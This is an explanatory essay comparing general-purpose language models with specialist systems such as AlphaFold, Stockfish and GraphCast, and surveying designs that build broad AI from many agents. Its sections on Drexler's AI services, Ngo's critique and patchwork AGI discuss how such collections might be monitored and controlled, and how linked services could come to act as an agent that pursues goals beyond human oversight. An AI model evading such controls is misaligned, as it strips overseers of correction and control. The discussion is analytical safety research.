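OpenAI (2026) attributes the proof to a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, aim it at this problem, or build a harness to search through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise describes a language model trained for general reasoning. The model was internal, so outsiders cannot verify this description. Even if the description is accurate, the model may have had a lot of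 mathematical practice, since companies train reasoning models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check.

Even so, the proof is good evidence of breadth within mathematics. The question is about geometry, but the construction depends on algebraic number theory, which studies how factorisation works in extensions of the whole numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 was much better at Olympiad geometry than at anything else, and a system built that way would have had no number theory to use.

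### Protein structures

Goldfeder and colleagues base much of their case for specialists on AlphaFold. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, which largely determine what they do. AlphaFold 2 takes the order of the amino acids, looks up the same protein in other species, and predicts the position of each atom. The comparison between species helps because two places in the chain that tend to change together over evolution probably touch in the folded protein. Part of the network also helps keep the estimated distances consistent, since the distances between any three points must form a triangle. In a 2020 contest on structures that biologists had worked out but not yet published, AlphaFold 2 reached a median accuracy of 92.4 out of 100.

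AlphaFold shows how well a focused program can do, but not that it would have done worse if DeepMind had also trained it on laundry videos. Researchers could settle that by training two networks on AlphaFold's data, with equal computation for proteins, and adding laundry videos to the training of one. The result could go either way. Biologists had measured only about 170,000 protein structures by 2020, and scarce data favours shared training, but it is hard to see how laundry videos would help a network predict protein structures.

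A language model could write out a predicted protein structure as text. A protein of 300 amino acids has roughly 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen, so its structure consists of about 7,200 coordinates. Predicting these accurately is difficult because almost nothing in ordinary writing helps determine where a particular atom goes.

A general model can also run AlphaFold as a tool. In a Stanford project called the Virtual Lab, language models planned the design of small antibodies against new variants of the coronavirus. They used specialist programs, including AlphaFold to predict protein shapes.

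### Chess

Language models play chess far worse than chess engines do, even though chess, unlike protein structures, is easy to put into words and the internet contains millions of games and a great deal of commentary.

In August 2025 Google's data science site Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models, which played without help from chess engines. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the match, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, roughly that of a casual club player. Some models lost games because they kept proposing illegal moves.

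The engine Stockfish has a rating of about 3,600 on lists that compare computer programs. If the two scales were the same, a gap of 2,400 points would give o3 an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(2400/400)) = 1 / 1,000,001

or about one point in a million games. Ratings from different groups of players are not strictly comparable, and language models have improved greatly since that tournament, so the present gap is probably smaller. But the engine is free and runs on a phone, while a reasoning model may write thousands of words before each move.

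Transformers, the type of network that language models use, can play chess well, so the design does not explain the language models' weakness at the game. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from ten million games, with each position labelled with Stockfish's estimate of who was winning. It chose moves without looking ahead and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It is much smaller than the models in the Kaggle tournament, but it played better because it was trained only on chess.

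An engine's other advantage is calculation. Stockfish examines millions of positions a second, so it can usually calculate whether a sacrifice works. A language model that reasons in words might examine a few hundred positions in several minutes. If it can write and run programs, it can overcome this limit by writing a chess engine. The resulting system would play excellent chess, but the engine would choose all the moves.

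### Weather and finance

A language model can read even less of the data used in weather forecasting. GraphCast, a program that Google DeepMind published in 2023, divides the world into a grid of 721 × 1,440 points and uses 227 measurements at each, such as temperature and wind at various heights. One snapshot of the atmosphere contains about 236 million numbers. Even if each number took only one token, a language model that reads up to a million tokens at a time could read less than half a percent of the snapshot. Engineers could compress the data, as they do with pictures, but would lose some of the detail that forecasts depend on.

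GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model, learned from 39 years of past weather data. It takes two snapshots of the weather six hours apart, predicts the next one, and repeats the step until it has a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one specialised chip. DeepMind compared it with the main European forecasting system, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 percent of the 1,380 combinations of measurement, height and time ahead that were tested. Both systems were built only for weather, so the result supports learning from data over simulation but does not measure how much accuracy a system loses by being general-purpose.

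Aurora, a Microsoft model published in 2025, is broader within the same field. Its developers first trained it on many weather and climate datasets, then tuned copies to predict air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. It beat established forecasting systems on most measures in each of these areas. One model can evidently support several tasks that involve the same physics, just as one model can handle related languages. Aurora's abilities are still limited to the Earth's air and water.

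In March 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, the best-known attempt to build a specialist language model for finance. The model had 50 billion parameters, and Bloomberg trained it from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text. It did better on financial tasks than general models of similar size.

Within months, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared BloombergGPT's published results with those of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in the same month. On questions about company reports that often needed several steps of arithmetic, GPT-4 answered about 76 percent correctly and BloombergGPT about 43 percent. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative. Models trained only to pick out the names of people and organisations in financial agreements still did better than GPT-4 at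 that task.

The comparison shows how quickly a general model can make an expensive domain model obsolete when the domain's tasks are mostly reading, writing and arithmetic. It does not show that financial training is useless. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used for GPT-4, but it was certainly much more than Bloomberg used, and training on some of Bloomberg's documents might also have improved GPT-4.

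### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton described a similar pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that during seventy years of AI research, methods that make good use of growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge of a field. For example, chess programs based on what masters know lost to programs that searched more deeply. Speech recognition systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to systems that learned from recordings.

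People often take the bitter lesson as a reason to prefer general models. The replacement of o1-ioi by o3 fits that lesson well. Engineers had written rules for how o1-ioi grouped and chose programs, but o3, which had more training, learned to check its own work instead.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but reject that inference. They distinguish knowing about a domain from focusing on it. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a program that predicts their shapes, but the program will still benefit from being trained only on proteins.

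AlphaFold's history supports the distinction. For AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, the developers simplified the part that compares related proteins and replaced a component designed around the geometry of amino acids with diffusion, the noise-removing method behind many picture generators. The new version had less built-in knowledge of proteins and covered more kinds of molecule, but its developers still trained it only on molecular biology. The chess transformer is another example, because its developers trained it only on chess but built almost no knowledge of the game into its design. Sutton's lesson is about how much knowledge engineers should build in, so it leaves open how wide a range of data they should use.

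Goldfeder and colleagues also compare a broad model, which has limited capacity, to an organism that is suited to many environments but never has the ideal traits for any one of them. This argument would be decisive if general and specialist models had the same budget, but they seldom do. If a company spends $1 billion on training a general model, and 5 percent of that training improves its mathematics, the company has spent $50 million on mathematics. A specialist with a total budget of $10 million would be at a disadvantage even if the rest of the general model's training contributed nothing. The general model's developers can afford this because customers who never ask about mathematics help pay for it.

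The comparison changes when almost none of a general model's training is relevant to the task. DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, in about four weeks on 32 chips, a tiny fraction of the computation a leading language model needs. If only a millionth of a general model's training concerns grids of air pressure, even a modest specialist can be trained with far more computation on that task.

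### Where specialists keep their lead

The table gives the most relevant comparison for each field. The dates matter because the chess and finance results come from models that their makers have since replaced several times.

| Domain | Leader | Margin | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests, single attempts | General (GLM-5.2) | 66.0% to 59.4% for specialised Ultra | Not reported | 2026 |
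| Olympiad mathematics | General (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42 to 30 for Nvidia's system, with different graders | $3.23 for the best run; about 4,800 chip-hours for Nvidia | 2026 |
| Protein structure | Specialist (AlphaFold) | No shared test | Not compared | 2020–2024 |
| Chess | Specialist (Stockfish) | Roughly 2,400 rating points | Free on a phone; thousands of words per move for a language model | 2025 |
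| Weather | Specialist (GraphCast) | No shared test | Under a minute on one chip | 2023 |
| Questions about company reports | General (GPT-4) | 76% to 43% for BloombergGPT | Not published for GPT-4 | 2023 |

General models lead in the three fields where people do the work by reading and writing, and where general training is therefore relevant. Specialists lead on proteins and weather, where the data are measurements. They also lead in chess, even though a game can be written down in a few lines of text. In both chess and weather, a good answer depends on millions of small numerical steps, which a dedicated program does efficiently and a language model does slowly, one token at a time.

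The need for exact answers does not by itself guarantee specialist systems an advantage over general models. A proof with one false step may receive no credit, and in 2024 that seemed a strong reason to use a formal system such as AlphaProof. A year later, general models were writing complete proofs in ordinary language. An Olympiad proof takes only a few pages, so a model can check it several times. Formal checking remains valuable for longer proofs that no one has time to read, but general models can also write proofs in the formal language Lean.

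Either a general or a specialised model can be cheaper. In Olympiad mathematics, the general model was both cheaper and better. In programming, the specialised Nano scored slightly higher than the unspecialised Ultra while using 3 billion parameters per token instead of 55 billion. A company that needs only short programs, millions of them a day, could save most of its computing bill by using Nano, but one that needs a few very hard programs would do better with GLM-5.2.

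Buyers also have reasons to choose a specialist system that test scores don't measure. A hospital's scan reader, for example, may already have a regulator's approval. Kerry and Mishra report in *The myth of the monolith* (2025) that most systems for medical imaging and self-driving cars use models tuned to their domain. But they also cite surveys showing that general tools were taking over some of the work in medical imaging and fraud detection.

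## Broad ability built from separate systems

A hospital can buy a scan reader for its radiologists and a language model for its letters, and the two together can do more than either one alone. Some researchers think broad AI should be built this way, from many systems with limited jobs and some way of passing work between them, instead of one system that does everything.

### Comprehensive AI services

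The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), shortly before language models became widely useful. He calls it comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task, meaning it delivers a particular result using limited time and resources. A bounded service may still draw on broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, which improves with knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, although the system uses that knowledge only to translate.

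A fixed set of services, however large, would be a multi-purpose system. Drexler's collection could go further because some of its services develop new ones. They would interpret a customer's request, design and train a program for it, test the program and improve it after release. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. If a request fell in a gap, the collection would send it to a service that can train a new program. If no known training method worked, a slower and more expensive service would research a new one. The first person to ask for a wedding seating plan might wait a day, but the next would get one in seconds because the program would already exist.

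Such a collection would be general-purpose in the strict sense, even if no single program in it were. But that depends on the services that develop other services. Drexler expected these to grow out of the gradual automation of AI research. Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method suggests that the hardest part of this work still needs people. Many gaps in the collection could be filled with much less work, such as training an existing model further on a few thousand examples.

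Drexler also thought it implausible that developers would do best by training a single system for tasks as different as witty conversation and skilful driving, and he found it hard to imagine what generalisation across all human knowledge could mean. Language models soon handled conversation, translation and programming with one set of parameters. Drexler later admitted that he had not foreseen how general they would be.

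### The safety case and its critics

Drexler argues that a collection of AI services could deliver all the particular results people want, so nobody needs to build a single system that pursues some goal indefinitely and improves itself along the way. Many writers on the dangers of advanced AI imagine that kind of system. Drexler also thinks a collection of services would be easier to control.

A service need not learn while it works. Drexler points out that an expert who took a drug that blocked new memories would still be an expert. So developers can test a fixed version of a program and release exactly that version. They can limit the information and computing power each service gets, and how it communicates with others. They can also have competing services propose designs and look for flaws in one another's, much as engineers use independent reviewers.

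The last of these safeguards works only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If each reviewer misses one dangerous flaw in ten, three reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated will all miss only one in a thousand. Three copies of one model may all miss the same flaws, in which case one in ten still gets through.

Drexler acknowledges that a collection of services could still be dangerous. Criminals could use the services, and somebody could use them to build the kind of agent he wants to avoid. Linked services might also begin to act like an agent without anyone intending it, and he sees no sharp boundary between a collection of services and an agent.

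*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) describes how that could happen in a company. One service advises on strategy and another carries out the advice. Once a human chief executive can no longer improve on either service, the owners have little reason to keep paying that person. The services then plan, act and respond to the results without a person in between, and the owners may tell them to maximise shareholder value. Each service could still be doing short, bounded tasks while the combined system pursued profit for decades. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

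Ngo's other main objection is that an integrated system may work better. Many tasks are hard to divide. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that job. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so separate services would duplicate many abilities. Ngo sees a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

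The success of language models supports Ngo on efficiency, at least for tasks that people do by reading and writing. It provides much less evidence about combining a language model with a weather program, since the two have so little to share. On safety, neither man had a working example to study in 2019, and they disagreed mostly about which kind of system companies would find profitable to build.

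### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that a collection of AI systems might become an AGI without anyone setting out to build one. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that a network of agents, which are AI programs that use tools and take many steps towards a goal, could do everything people routinely do even if no single agent could. The agents would pass each task to whichever of them had the right skill or tool. Shared standards for communication between programs, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make this easier.

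The change could be gradual, as the network acquired more skills, or sudden, if someone introduced a much better program for dividing up work. The network might not need a central coordinator, because agents could find each other and buy the skills they lacked.

Tomašev and colleagues support the hypothesis mainly by analogy with companies and markets, which achieve things no individual could, and by arguing that the best model costs too much for most jobs, so customers will keep using cheaper agents that are good enough. They report no experiment in which a network crossed the threshold. They also rely partly on the weakness of individual agents, noting that most models could only manage software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. That limit has risen quickly. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and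 are getting harder to measure*, put public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks. A model that can do more by itself needs other agents less often, although using them may still be cheaper.

### Small models and the cost of serving them

Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) make the economic argument in more detail in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. An agent may call a language model hundreds of times in one job, and most of the calls are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a form that another program will read. Belcak and colleagues argue that small models can handle these calls. By "small" they mean fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

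One proposal is for developers to record an agent's calls, remove private data, group similar calls together, and train a small model for each group. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are usually enough to train each small model. A large model remains available for conversation and difficult reasoning.

Belcak and colleagues cite published test results as evidence that small models are good enough, including one in which a model with 8 billion parameters did better than GPT-4o at calling software tools. They also examined three existing agents and estimated that small models could reliably handle 40, 60 and 70 percent of their model calls. They judged this from the kinds of calls each agent makes, and did not replace the models and measure the results.

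"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. Suppose the small model costs a twentieth as much and every call to the large model costs the same. Moving 60 percent of calls to small models would then reduce the bill to 0.4 + 0.6/20, or 43 percent of what it was. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the large model would be left with the longer and harder calls. Mistakes by the small models would also offset some of the saving, whether the large model has to repeat the work or the mistakes go unnoticed.

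Belcak and colleagues also acknowledge that one popular general model can keep a company's chips busy, while a small specialist model may get too few requests to do so. If the small model's chips are idle 95 percent of the time, each request costs 20 times as much as it would at full load, which cancels the twentyfold saving. Several small models can share the same chips, so the problem may be solvable, but Belcak and colleagues regard the question of cost as open and dependent on the case.

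### A society of domain experts

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) want specialist AI models to surpass people, each in its own field. They call this domain-specific superintelligence (DSS) and imagine a "DSS society" of small expert models. A small general-purpose model would divide each request among them. Asked to evaluate a new medicine, it might send some questions to a legal model and others to a biochemistry model. The two models would then reconcile their answers.

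Belova and colleagues at Princeton University argue that language models reason deeply only in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where people have already written down precise concepts and rules. They would therefore give each specialist an explicit structure for its field, such as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. One link might connect a drug to an enzyme it blocks, and another the enzyme to a disease. A program can follow both links to generate a training question about the drug and the disease, and a chain of reasoning that it can check against the graph.

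They expect such a society to use orders of magnitude less energy per request than a giant model, because only the relevant specialists would run. It could also approach the breadth of AGI as people added more specialists, which would make a single giant model unnecessary. Their evidence is indirect. They cite studies in which carefully chosen training data made up for having less of it, and specialist systems such as AlphaGeometry 2. General models have since solved Olympiad problems without a formal language, so that example no longer shows that formal structure is necessary. The rules of geometry are also much easier to write down than those of family law, where what counts as a "reasonable" arrangement depends on the family.

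### One request, step by step

Tomašev and colleagues use a financial report to illustrate how agents divide work. Suppose a bank employee asks for a report on a chain of bakeries that has applied for a loan. The division of work among agents below is theirs, but the mistakes are invented.

| Step | Agent | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Split the request and assign the parts | A, the coordinator | Does not ask about existing debts |
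| Find news and company filings | B, which can search | Finds a different company with a similar name |
| Extract revenue and profit | C, which reads documents | Reads thousands of pounds as millions |
| Calculate trends | D, which runs code | Compares a full year with half a year |
| Write the report | A | Overlooks one of the other mistakes |

Agent A divides the task and chooses the specialists. It could choose by reading a description of each specialist, but Drexler suggests a faster method for very large collections. Each task and specialist gets a list of numbers, and training adjusts the lists so that a specialist's numbers resemble those of the tasks it suits. Suppose each list has only two numbers. The task of extracting revenue has the list (0.8, 0.6), the document reader has (0.6, 0.8) and a translator has (1, 0). To compare two lists, the software multiplies the matching numbers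 and adds the results. The document reader scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the translator scores 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, so the software chooses the document reader. Real lists have tens to thousands of numbers. Drexler cites a method that finds the 100 closest matches among more than ten million lists within milliseconds.

Finding a specialist can therefore take very little computation. But the method works only after something has divided the request into suitable parts, and it is least reliable for tasks unlike any in its training data.

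The example has no separate checker, so A is also the last agent that could detect a mistake. If each of the five steps is right 95 percent of the time and later steps never correct earlier ones, 77 percent of reports will be entirely right. If the bank added a checker that caught four fifths of the faulty reports, never rejected a good one, and sent those it caught back for another attempt, the share of faulty reports reaching the employee would fall from 23 percent to between 5 and 6 percent.

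Some checks need little knowledge of finance. A program can repeat D's calculations, and another agent can compare C's figures with the original filing. Noticing that the report never mentions debt is harder, because the checker has to know what a lender needs. Separate judges can also be too generous, as they were in Nvidia's Mathematical Olympiad entry.

### GPT-5's router

OpenAI released a system with a much simpler division of work to a very large number of users. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT included a router that sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned before answering. The router mainly controlled how much effort went into each answer. It did not split a request among specialists and combine their results, as agent A does.

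GPT-5's router, which switches between its models, had problems early on. In an update reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI said the router had been down for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". It was also changing the point at which the router chose one model over the other. The founder of an AI sales company told Fortune (2025) that good routing felt like magic and bad routing felt broken. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routers, told the magazine he believed GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he could not confirm this.

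In December OpenAI removed ChatGPT's router, which switched automatically between a fast model and a reasoning model, for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. They would get the fast model unless they chose the reasoning model from a menu, according to a release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent in four months, but that fewer people were using ChatGPT each day because they preferred speed to better answers. Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught people why a slower answer is often better.

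The 7 percent figure measures how often people used the reasoning model, not how often the router was right. Suppose a router sends 70 of every 1,000 questions to the reasoning model. If exactly those 70 needed it, the router made no mistakes. But if 150 questions needed it and the router sent only 40 of them, along with 30 easy ones, it missed nearly three quarters of the hard questions. It still made the right choice for 860 of the 1,000, while a router that always chose the fast model would be right about 850. A company that wanted to know how well its router worked would have to put the same questions to both models and report the mistakes on hard and easy questions separately, along with the cost and delay.

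The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence against routing in general. It shows that the choice of model should take the user's time into account, and that a router can improve answers and still make a product less popular. Models that combine both modes, such as Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4, avoid part of the problem, because choosing the wrong mode does not send the question to a model with less knowledge.

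### Whether the coordinator has to be general

Ngo's doubts about combining services apply most strongly to the coordinator. If it has to make services work together on any new task, it will need a broad understanding of the world. A collection of specialists might then be general only because it contained a general system. Ngo adds that a coordinator monitoring complicated plans would have to work over long periods, so it would lack the short, bounded tasks that were supposed to make services safe.

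In the essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler largely accepts the first point. He now expects large general models to do the coordinating, and calls generality a specialised role. He argues that a coordinator needs to know what to ask and can leave the detailed knowledge to others. His example is Biomni, a research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools and consults 59 databases.

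Drexler also argues that specialised models make better use of a training budget. Larger models need more training data, so a model ten times the size costs about a hundred times as much to train. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could pay for 10,000 models with 5 billion each, which would have a hundred times as many parameters in total. But each small model would learn from a hundredth as much data as the large one, and all 10,000 would spend part of their capacity on the same grammar and common knowledge. He acknowledges other drawbacks, including the time experts would need to choose training data and evaluate the results.

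A coordinator needs to understand less about each part of the work when that part is easy to describe and check. A builder who can't wire a house can still hire an electrician, because the job has a name and an inspector can test the result. A coordinator can also ask for a program that passes a set of tests without being able to write it. Its task is harder when nobody has named the job. If someone says "my father has stopped opening his post", the father may need help with his eyesight, his debts or his memory, and the coordinator has to consider all three before it can call on a specialist.

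The proposals differ less on this than their titles suggest. The DSS society has a small general-purpose model at the front, and Biomni uses a language model to direct its work. Belcak and colleagues describe two arrangements. In one, a language model directs the work, and it can be large. In the other, a programmer's ordinary code calls small models in a set order. The second arrangement needs no general model, but the programmer has to foresee the kinds of request it will receive, so the system is multi-purpose rather than general-purpose. In a market without a coordinator, the coordinator's work still has to be done, but it is spread among the buyers, because an agent that buys a skill has to recognise what it lacks and judge what it has bought.

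An experiment could measure how much of a collection's generality comes from the coordinator. Researchers would keep the specialists the same, replace the coordinator with progressively weaker models, and test each version on familiar and unfamiliar requests. If performance fell mainly on the unfamiliar requests, the coordinator was supplying most of the generality. Researchers would also test the strongest coordinator alone. If it did nearly as well without the specialists, they were adding little except perhaps lower costs.

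Even if the coordinator were general, the specialists could still be useful, as AlphaFold is to a language model that runs it. But the safety case would change, because a general system would be deciding what all the others did. Drexler points out that such a model could direct enormous resources while having few abilities of its own. Developers could restrict which services it contacted and record every instruction it sent, which they cannot do with the internal steps of a single network. But those controls would have to work against a system that understood many of the tasks it was delegating.

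### Testing, regulating and blaming a collection

Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes such systems as changing groups of abilities, and his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". Testers still have to decide what to test. They can examine each model separately, but separate scores may not reveal what the models can do together. Even a change of harness can make a large difference, as the different ARC-AGI-3 scores for the same model showed. Testing the whole collection solves this problem only until somebody adds an agent or replaces the coordinator.

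Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no single member can solve, across enough kinds of work to count as general. Without the breadth requirement, a calculator and a translation program would qualify, because together they can convert the prices in a Portuguese catalogue, which neither can do alone. Tomašev and colleagues would also watch for groups of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information, and for a rise in the difficulty of the tasks that groups complete. They admit that there may be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives.

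Including people complicates the definition, because almost any collection of systems becomes general if it can hand difficult tasks to a person. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that hired people for narrow jobs or physical work as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the network itself set the objectives and coordinated the work. By that standard, a bank employee who asks four agents for a report is using tools, while a network that decided to investigate the bakeries and paid someone to count their customers would be closer to a patchwork AGI.

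Regulation raises a similar difficulty. The European Union's usual threshold for a general-purpose model is based on the computation used to train a single model. A company could in principle combine fifty small models that each fall below the threshold, and together they might cover as many tasks as a large model that is subject to the rules. Drexler warns more broadly that regulation tends to be designed for a stable product, and that limits on computing power will matter less if cheap models can achieve more together.

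Responsibility is hardest to assign when the agents have different owners. If the bank lends too much because C misread the bakeries' revenue, the bank could blame C's owner for the error, A's owner for failing to notice it, or its own employee for trusting the report. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". They propose that every agent should have an identity tied to a legal owner and a tamper-proof record of its actions, and that agents should deposit money before risky work and lose it if they act negligently. The record would show that C confused thousands with millions, but a court or a contract would still have to determine whether A had a duty to check.
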